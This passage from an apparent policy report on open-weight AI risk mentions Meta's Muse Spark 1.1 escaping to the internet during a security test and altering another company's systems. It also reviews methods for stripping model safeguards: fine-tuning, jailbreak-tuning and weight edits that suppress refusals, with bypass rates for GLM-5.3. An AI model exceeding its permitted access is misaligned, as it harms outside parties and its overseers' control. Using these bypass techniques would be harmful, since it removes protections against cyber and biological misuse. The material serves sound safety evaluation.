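A later and broader review by the research organisation RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), argues that developers mostly use methods designed for closed models and so overlook risks specific to open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches and applies them to 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, labelled PE1 to PE4, and most met none. These results describe how developers test their models and do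 not show that the other 36 families are dangerous. The review does not cover Inkling, which was released too late to be included.

Government testing may not fill the gap. Little is publicly known about the US government's voluntary safety review programme for AI models. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, the programme apparently excludes open-weight models, though CAISI has tested some.

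### Who sets the adversary's budget

In its study, OpenAI, the model's developer, decided how much the imaginary adversary could spend. The study's distinction between training gpt-oss further and building such a model from scratch is less clear than it looks. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors to train gpt-oss-120b. At $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, within the range of the budget Wallace and colleagues gave their adversary. Failed experiments, data and staff would add a great deal to the cost. But this adversary seems to lack mainly expertise, which is harder to estimate than the price of computing.

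Richer organisations could also increase the danger by accident. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method and gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's definition of the adversary excluded such cases, and OpenAI had not asked METR to consider them.

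Testing a model at only one large budget also doesn't show what people could do with little money. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer could therefore report the model's capability at several budgets, perhaps $100, $10,000 and $1 million. If most of the dangerous ability appears at $100, the release deserves more concern than if it appears only at $1 million, because many more people can afford to modify the model.

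### Whether the developer tried hard enough

A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to settle for a weak attack on it, because a weak attack makes the model look safe. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their own attack. Their specialist training data was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the models simple tools and did not restore the hazardous biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, they tried several additional ways to improve the cybersecurity results, and none added more than four percentage points. This suggests that those methods could not have raised the results much further, though a different method might have.

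Wallace and colleagues also got round the refusals of rival open models but did not fine-tune them as they did gpt-oss. This probably makes gpt-oss look like a larger addition to existing risk than it was, since an adversary could have improved the rivals too. An incomplete attack on gpt-oss itself makes the release look safer than it was. They could not say how large either error was.

Outside review offers some protection. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA. METR judged that OpenAI had fully implemented five of the six urgent recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 overall, while METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR classed one as only partly addressed.

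However, METR reviewed the method without running the experiments, and OpenAI limited the review to changes it could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI asked it to remove a reference to an earlier draft of the paper.

The urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose them. The thresholds matter because, according to METR, o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, so METR thought a model's classification might depend heavily on that one test. Without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell how close the modified gpt-oss came to High.

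### What benchmark scores stand for

ProtocolQA has 108 questions. If they were a random sample from a larger pool of such questions, a model that could correctly answer half the pool would typically score between about 41% and 59% on the test, a range that includes the expert baseline of 54%. Comparing models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, but Wallace and colleagues still warn that random variation makes it hard to say whether two models are equally capable.

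A more basic problem is that most of the biology tests use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Finding a mistake in a written procedure is relevant to making a weapon, but a person would also have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. A high score may therefore exaggerate the danger. The modified gpt-oss beat experts at long written answers but did worse than they did at correcting laboratory procedures, so the choice of test affects how dangerous the model appears.

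The tests may also miss real danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They call for benchmarks covering the main elements such a project needs to succeed. If they are right, a model could fall below OpenAI's threshold and still be dangerous, and o3 would be a poor measure of safety. Trials with novices doing harmless laboratory work would provide more direct evidence than written questions, although nobody could repeat them for every modification an adversary might make.

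The cybersecurity tests are easier to interpret when a model fails. Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all five simulated network attacks, so they took the models' scores of zero as strong evidence that the models lacked essential skills. But when every model scores zero, the test can't distinguish a model that nearly succeeded from one that never came close. It also gives little warning of rapid improvement. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a different simulated attack.

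### What later tools add

A released model's weights stay the same while the tools around them improve. Wallace and colleagues mention, but did not test, software that divides a task among several copies of a model and tracks progress. Such software had improved performance in earlier research. A later adversary could also combine gpt-oss with a stronger model or give it better search tools. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

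Cheaper computing helps adversaries too, because it lets them make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts with the formula

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt and α allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. With p at 10%, twelve independent attempts give a 72% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, the chance falls to 31%, because a model that misses the solution once tends to miss it again. The estimate in the previous section that ten attempts would give Kimi K3 a 65% chance assumed independence, so it may be too high.

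Wallace and colleagues estimated from their results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. They thought this might be practical for a well-funded group searching publicly available code for flaws, but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network. As computing gets cheaper, more people can afford to search public code this way, but repeated attempts on a live network remain about as likely to be detected.

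Developers and public institutes could retest widely used open models when better tools appear or prices fall sharply. If gpt-oss proved more dangerous than it seemed in 2025, hospitals and software companies could strengthen their defences. Evaluators would also learn how far the original tests had underestimated the model, which would help them decide how much margin to allow for the next one.

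## Safeguard durability: whether protections survive changes to the weights

OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing before they measured how dangerous it could become. The more time, money, data or skill an adversary needs to undo a safeguard in this way, the more durable the safeguard is. Durability is separate from capability, which is what the model can do once the safeguard is gone. A model with little knowledge of pathogens may lose its safeguards in minutes without becoming dangerous, but safeguards may be all that prevents a more knowledgeable model from being dangerous.

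Evaluators can measure how much a model's safeguards reduce its danger by testing it with and without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) provides free software for this comparison and reports that Meta generally published no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. A durability test also has to measure how much effort it takes to remove the safeguards.

### Harm and ability after tampering

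A durability test has to report both how harmful the model becomes after tampering and how much general ability it keeps, because either figure alone can mislead. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could make a model very hard to misuse by overwriting its weights with random noise, which would also make it useless.

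An attack that fine-tunes a model heavily may also leave it willing to answer any request but unable to answer well. In *TAMPERBENCH*, a set of standard tests for tamper resistance, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they chose the attack settings only to maximise harmful answers, the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell from 59% to 18%. Its answers looked harmful but would probably have been of little practical use to a criminal.

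Hossain and colleagues therefore set a limit. Let H(a) be the model's harm score after an attack a, let U(a) be its general ability after that attack, and let U₀ be its ability before any attack. The result they report is

the highest H(a) among attacks for which U(a) ≥ 0.9 × U₀

so an attack that destroys more than a tenth of the model's ability does not count. The limit is a matter of judgement. When they allowed a loss of 20%, the harm scores rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models.

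This rule compares the attacked model with the released model, which the defence may already have damaged. Suppose a defence cuts a model's test score from 45% to 18%. An attack then has to preserve a score of only about 16% to count as successful. Evaluators should therefore also report how much the defence reduced the model's ability before any attack.

### Filtering the training data

Most safeguards train a model not to output dangerous material it has learned. A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning that material by removing it from the text used in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model acquires most of its knowledge.

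In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models without knowledge related to biological weapons, using harmless specialist knowledge as a stand-in. Their software first searched every training document for terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. It kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of these terms. A small language model could then check the rest to determine which to remove. This check used 0.83% as much computing as training the main model.

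The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on unfiltered text. For most of their training, two filtered versions used text screened by the word list alone, which removed 8.4% of the documents. They differed in a short final stage, where the milder version used the second check to keep harmless documents that the word list would have removed.

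The standard multiple-choice test can overstate what a model knows, because always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test that never showed the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

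They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The attack took about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after pretraining. Even fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text quickly undid those added protections, but it did not improve the filtered models' performance on the biology questions.

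One other attack, which altered the models' internal calculations while they answered, was more successful. It produced surprisingly good results on the multiple-choice questions, but not on the harder version. The researchers suspected that it had improved the models' guessing without supplying the missing knowledge.

Each attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be a larger obstacle than the computing. The documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and they think an adversary might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a good collection. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether data is a meaningful obstacle. The need to gather data would probably hinder novices more than trained biologists, who know which papers to collect.

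### When the user supplies the missing information

O'Brien and colleagues also used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. They asked each question with and without the relevant summary, and the filtered models answered well when given the summary.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. This is convincing for simple facts but weaker for a complicated procedure, because a novice may find the right paper without understanding it. A filtered model might also search badly, as people outside a field tend to do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models that lack knowledge of a field are worse at finding and using its literature.

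One of the added protections, circuit breaking, stopped the models from using the summaries. Combining it with filtering also improved resistance to some other attacks. But no combination withstood an adversary who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

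### The weaker result in gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered hazardous biology content out of the training data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found this filtering ineffective, according to Casper and colleagues. The two results are hard to compare because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much computing they used to filter it.

Model size may be part of the explanation, since gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion parameters, some 17 times as many as the models in O'Brien and colleagues' study. Larger models can learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether such models need more extensive filtering. The strictness of the filter may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and lost many harmless documents that a company selling a general-purpose model would have more reason to keep.

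O'Brien and colleagues' models were also much weaker than commercial ones. They handled only text, were not trained to follow instructions, and were less capable than other open models of their size. The experiment is good evidence that filtering can work, but a developer's statement that it filtered its data is weak evidence of durability unless the developer also discloses what it removed and tests the finished model.

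### Which harms filtering suits

Filtering seems to work best for specialised knowledge, which is precise and appears in only a small share of documents. A model can't easily infer the details of an unusual laboratory technique from unrelated documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific or engineering field gives more durable protection than removing a narrow topic within it. That may be because the surrounding knowledge helps the model fill a narrow gap.

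Filtering pretraining data works less well for simple behaviours, such as using abusive language or agreeing to harmful requests. Other researchers filtered out toxic text and found that, after safety training, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested versions of one such model and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that these behaviours need no precise knowledge, so a model can produce them without seeing many examples. Some exposure may help if a model needs to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

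Filtering poses a different problem when harmful and useful work require the same skills. A clear account of a software flaw can help readers repair or exploit it, so a filter that removes such accounts also makes the model worse at defence. Casper and colleagues treat separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. Until someone answers it, filtering may offer little protection in cybersecurity, where open models have recently improved quickly.

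### Protections added after pretraining

Some methods add protection to a finished model, which makes them much cheaper to try than methods that require training a new one. The most familiar is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Unlearning methods try to suppress the dangerous knowledge itself. Circuit breaking, for example, trains a model so that text on a dangerous subject disrupts its internal calculations, while other text barely affects them.

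Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for later attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues' method, called TAR, begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each round, the software simulates an adversary fine-tuning a copy of the model and measures how well the attack worked. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same kind of attack would work less well, while trying to preserve the model's other abilities. The training looks for the weights θ that minimise

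λ₁ × E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

The first term is the average failure of the safeguard after a simulated attack, and the second is the loss of ordinary ability. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to control how much each term counts. A large λ₁ favours resistance to attack, possibly at the expense of usefulness.

When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the adversary's errors large, the attack stalled for a few steps and then recovered. Rewarding the model for remaining uncertain about its answers after the attack worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated adversary at every step. They tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that it withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

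O'Brien and colleagues argue that methods of this kind struggle because they seldom change the model's knowledge deeply. An adversary then only has to restore access to knowledge the model still holds, which takes much less training than teaching it a new subject.

### What TamperBench found

Hossain and colleagues set out to compare models and defences under the same conditions, because earlier studies had used different attacks and measures. They tested 21 open-weight models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, published by the inventors of those defences.

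Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless material, as an ordinary business might. Six used harmful examples, and one changed the model's internal calculations without changing its weights. For each combination of model and attack, the software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the limit on how much ability the model could lose. An automated grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

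Every model had a worst score above 0.74. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with tricks for getting past refusals. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, but by less. Larger models did no better in a smaller set of trials, where Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after one kind of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

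Two of the defended models show why harm and ability belong together. CRL is a method related to circuit breaking.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | General ability before any attack | Worst harm score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | about 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL | about 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 0.18 | 0.76 |

CRL kept the model useful but barely changed the worst result. TAR reduced the harm score somewhat, but the model lost more than half of its measured ability. About eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. A developer is unlikely to release a model this damaged, and if one did, people would probably choose a different model.

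Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. None withstood all the attacks while preserving the model's usefulness. TAR lowered the average score for malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

These results concern a model's willingness to give harmful answers, and the grader did not check whether the answers would work in a laboratory or on a real network. Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the findings of *Deep Ignorance*.

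### Why developers and outside testers disagree

Casper and colleagues report that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. Outside testers have found resistance to several hundred steps at best. Part of this gap may come from comparing examples with steps. At 16 examples per step, as in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, 10,000 examples amount to 625 steps. Hossain and colleagues restate the developers' claims as thousands of steps, which makes the gap look larger.

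How durable a defence appears depends on the strength of the attack used to test it. Several developers designed their defences for weak adversaries, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack with at most 64 training steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. After they tuned one defence, Booster, against this attack, it cut Qwen3-8B's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, the model's harm score was at least 0.82 with every version of Booster they tried. A developer could truthfully report only the result from the weaker attack and give readers far too much confidence in the defence.

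Inventors of a defence also choose which results to emphasise. The appendix to *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced the RepNoise defence, describes a stronger attack that defeated it. The researchers left this attack out of the main text because they wanted to show conditions in which other methods had succeeded. The appendix also reports that the defence was very sensitive to the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. RepNoise withstood three passes through the attack data with one seed, but the same attack settings defeated it in a single pass with another. All the main results used one standard seed.

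A later comparison in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that testing on a single seed can favour the less reliable defence. On the first seed, RepNoise had a harm score of 15.7, better than the 27.5 of BECON, a rival defence. On two further seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored about 24.6 both times.

When Tamirisa and colleagues found attacks that broke earlier versions of TAR, they added them to their tests. This was a sensible way to improve TAR, but it meant that the finished method had already been through some of the tests used to judge it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), from Princeton and Google, examined several durability claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and warned against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Qi's team found that TAR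 resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities.

A more convincing test would have outsiders attack the safeguard after its developers had finished it. The outsiders would choose the attacks, search for effective settings and repeat the runs with several seeds. They would report the number of examples, the number of training steps and how much ability the model had lost at each stage. Developers' own tests are still useful for finding faults, and the failures they report deserve more trust than the successes because developers have no reason to exaggerate failures.

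The filtering result needs the same scrutiny, because O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. Stephen Casper co-led that study, led the review that presents filtering as promising and helped to write *TAMPERBENCH*, so the agreement among the three papers is not fully independent. However, O'Brien and colleagues ran longer attacks than any earlier study they compared, reported where filtering failed and published their models for others to attack.

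Outside testers should also try attacks that involve no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations without changing the weights, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning. A safeguard that survives thousands of fine-tuning steps offers little protection if one of these methods gets past it.

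## From test results to a release decision

A developer that knows how dangerous its model could become after tampering, and how easily its safeguards can be removed, still has to decide whether to publish the weights, delay their release, restrict them to approved users or keep them private. Test scores alone are not enough to make this decision, because someone also has to judge how much risk is too much.

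The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes how to make the release decision for the most capable open models. The Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. They adapted it from a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, which defines "red lines" (outcomes that nobody should accept) and "yellow lines" (early warnings that call for stronger precautions). In the adapted version, they consider how those lines should move when the developer loses control of the model at release.

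### Four dimensions of risk

Concordia AI and Z.ai ask developers to consider four things together. The deployment environment is where people will run the model and under what oversight. For an open model, this could be a hospital, a bank or a hobbyist's computer, in any country. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including careless businesses as well as criminals. Enabling capability is what the model makes possible without its safeguards, and the framework uses worst-case capability for open weights. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It is higher, for example, when software is up to date or when companies that make DNA to order check what customers are buying.

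The environment, the threat source and the capability together determine how much risk a release creates. Resilience determines how much risk society can absorb, and a model crosses the threshold when its release would create more than that. A model that is too dangerous to release this year could therefore be acceptable next year if defences have improved.

The framework refers to the resilience of "the receiving society", but people in many societies can download publicly released weights. Even if a well-defended bank can cope with the release, someone could use the weights to attack a rural clinic with ten-year-old software. A cautious developer would have to judge resilience by the places least able to defend themselves, and the framework doesn't explain how.

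People who might misuse a model differ in skill and resources. Ordinary users rely on published tricks for getting past refusals, while skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build software around it, and the best-resourced actors have money and expertise comparable to the original developer's. These groups also help each other. For example, once a professional team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, an ordinary user can download it. The developer therefore can't assume that only experts will benefit from a difficult modification.

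### Why open models get a lower threshold

Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may give a novice more than a 5% chance of completing a certain attack. If a company's filters and account bans stop three-quarters of attempts on its hosted model, that model could have a 20% success rate without these defences and still meet the limit. An open model has no such defences, so its success rate can't exceed 5%.

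The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be. In this example, the difference depends entirely on how well the hosted model's defences work. If they stopped only a tenth of attempts, the hosted model's limit would be about 5.6%, and the two kinds of model should be treated almost the same. Concordia AI and Z.ai acknowledge that hosted models also have weaknesses, since customers can sometimes remove safeguards by fine-tuning a model through the company's own service.

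A developer could also count the same danger twice. If it tested a version with the safeguards removed, the result already reflects their loss, so it shouldn't also lower the threshold for that reason. The developer still has other reasons for extra caution, because more people can attempt an attack with an open model, better tools may raise the model's capability later, and the developer can't withdraw it after a mistake.

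### Green, yellow and red

The framework sorts models into three zones, each with a recommended decision.

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that people modify maliciously | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved users or a hosted service |
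| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone release until a new evaluation |

The yellow zone is hard to apply to open models because the usual precautions for a hosted model, such as identity checks, filters and monitoring, do not protect against misuse of a downloaded copy. A staged release that ends with a public download should therefore end in the green zone. Otherwise, the developer has only postponed a risk that it considered too high for unrestricted release. The framework doesn't specify what must change between the first and last stages to justify the public download.

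If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can do little. Hosting sites, software companies and public authorities then have to limit the damage.

### Whether "holistic judgment" can bind a developer

Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend setting thresholds through "a holistic judgment" of the four dimensions, without a separate test for each. Two developers could look at the same results and put a model in different zones without breaking the framework. For the framework to bind developers, outsiders need to be able to tell when a developer has broken it.

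The framework's advice on how thoroughly to test a model has a similar weakness. It recommends the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below. But a model can be better than the closed models at finding software flaws and worse at exploiting them, as GLM-5.3 is according to Z.ai's own figures. The developer then chooses which comparison determines the level of testing.

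There are good reasons to avoid fixed numerical limits. Benchmarks go out of date, sometimes within months, and a developer can train its model to stay just below a limit. Societal resilience has no agreed unit of measurement. Numerical limits also don't guarantee accountability. OpenAI kept its thresholds for gpt-oss secret, so outsiders couldn't check its decision against them.

A developer could bind itself to some extent without giving up its judgement. Before testing, it could publish the tests it will run, the results that would delay release, and which person or committee will decide. It might promise, for example, to hold back the weights if a version without refusals completes any of ten simulated network attacks. If it later decided the rule was too strict, it could depart from it but would have to explain why publicly. The framework already recommends several parts of this, including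 detailed documentation and full access for auditors before release, but it doesn't combine them into a commitment that an outsider could enforce.

### What each stage of a release can reveal

Staged release lets the developer learn about the model while the developer can still decide against a wider release. It also gives defenders time to prepare. What the developer learns depends on who has access at each stage.

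| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it probably can't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | How dangerous the model becomes after fine-tuning | Which attacks its own staff have failed to think of |
| Selected partners | Faults and uses that experts outside the company find | How changed weights behave, if partners only have hosted access |
| Public hosted service | How large numbers of people use the model and evade its safeguards | What people do when nobody is monitoring them |
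| Public weights | Which modified versions people publish, and what independent researchers find | Most private use |

A short trial with a few partners can easily miss a rare failure. If a model does something seriously harmful in 1% of tasks, partners who try 300 independent tasks still have about a 5% chance of seeing no such failure. A public service would expose the problem much faster, since people might give it 300 tasks in a few seconds. Partners are also unlikely to try criminal uses unless the developer asks them to, so their good experience with a model is weak evidence about misuse.

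Giving defenders time requires a different schedule. Anthropic initially restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated exploits by itself, to trusted organisations. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. After a flaw is found, the software's maker has to write a fix and users have to install it, so a delay helps defenders only if it lasts long enough for both steps. Epoch AI's October experiment with GLM-5.3 and Firefox shows that even the time between writing a fix and installing it can be dangerous.

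### GLM-5.3 before release

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find such flaws. Selected security partners would use it first in controlled settings while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters add that only verified users would get the model's most sensitive cybersecurity functions.

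Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public. From then on, the restriction to verified users could therefore apply only on Z.ai's own service. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model's weights were still to come.

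Z.ai published results from two benchmarks. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. Z.ai reported 83.8% for Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's score but well below Mythos 5's 78.0%. In a separate timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, compared with 247 for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen noted that nobody outside Z.ai had verified the CyberGym scores.

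Opinions about the danger already differed. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI's article suggested that the alarm might be exaggerated, citing the July test of Kimi K3, until then the leading open model. Kimi K3 had not achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with safeguards off, had done so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3's failure was poor evidence about GLM-5.3, which had scored 22 percentage points higher on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests.

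### What testers found afterwards

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far and estimated that the model trailed the leading American systems by about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI later estimated the lag at six to seven months.

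Anthropic's report followed on 29 September. According to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026), GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Z.ai's much higher figure of 54.4% probably includes partial progress, since CAISI breaks the benchmark down into milestones on the way to a full exploit.

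Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards, and simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that the released model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. After Anthropic's researchers altered the weights to suppress refusals, GLM-5.3 refused only 6% of the time and the Flash version 14%. Kumari adds that the altered GLM-5.3 could still perform most of its normal tasks.

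The Flash version was dangerous in its own right. Given public information about two flaws, it combined the flaws into an exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention, for $20.40. That result makes Z.ai's decision to publish this smaller model first look questionable, although nobody has shown that the same attack would have been impossible with other available models.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, examined the model after Anthropic did. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model, and refused none of the offensive tasks. Leading closed models completed nine of ten and 12 of 12 in separate tests that were not identical. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that Irregular also tested whether the model could find flaws in open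 source code. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined, so some scores may overstate its ability to find unfamiliar flaws. CyberGym uses known flaws, so memory could have raised that score too, though Irregular's result doesn't establish that it did.

| | What Z.ai announced | What others found later |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 84.5% on CyberGym | Irregular found heavy use of remembered code in its own test |
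| Building exploits | 54.4% on ExploitBench, well behind Mythos 5 | Fasano and colleagues found it about level with the older Mythos Preview |
| Safeguards | Screening, monitoring and training to refuse | Fasano and colleagues bypassed them at least 64% of the time |
| Cost of an exploit | No figure in the launch coverage | Epoch AI paid roughly $1,000 for each Firefox exploit |

The later tests mostly confirmed that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Z.ai had indicated, but they revealed much more about how little its safeguards would hinder an attacker. Z.ai could have learned this before publishing the weights, because Anthropic's techniques were simple and needed no evidence from real use. Z.ai's announcement of extra protections doesn't show whether it ran similar tests and considered the results acceptable, or didn't run them.

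By 6 October, more than a month after the weights became public, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and investigators may see the damage without learning which model helped to cause it.

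### What the assessors stand to gain

Z.ai helped write the framework that presents GLM-5.3's release as a practical example of staged access. The framework states that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, and cites the company's post of 14 August. Z.ai wrote that post two weeks before the weights were due, so it shows what the company planned and can't confirm that the evaluations were completed first. The framework also omits what the security partners found and which zone the model belonged in.

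Concordia AI also has an interest in the example. On the day of the announcement, its researcher Gabriel Wagner told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese risk management was becoming more sophisticated. He may well be right, and a two-week delay is better than none. But Concordia AI then wrote a framework with the company he had praised, and he is among the people thanked in it for their feedback.

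Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was considering going public. A report that a cheaper open competitor is dangerous could help its business, as could the claim that the same attacks failed against Claude. Anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the attacks, but outsiders can test Claude only through the access Anthropic allows. CAISI and Irregular also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model, so that part of the case doesn't depend on Anthropic. But CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, and Irregular sells security testing.

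### Whether the US should review open models before release

CAISI published its findings about three weeks after Z.ai had planned to release the weights, too late to influence the decision. The US government's voluntary review programme apparently still excluded open-weight models in August 2026. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a campaign against restrictions on Chinese open models, led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. The policy may not last, as Axios reported a day after his article appeared that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models. The European Union already requires developers to test open models that pose the most serious risks.

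MacCarthy agrees with the campaigners that banning open models altogether would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason to exempt open models from safety checks. He gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Publishing them would not make such an accident less likely, so a government that wants to check the closed version has the same reason to check the open one.

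Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test what remains, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model is still acceptable, it matters much less that users can remove the safeguards within minutes. This is a better answer to opponents who call reviewing open models pointless than MacCarthy's, which is that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a copy on their outputs. MacCarthy's answer is only partly convincing, since a company can refuse a fine-tuning request or close a suspicious account.

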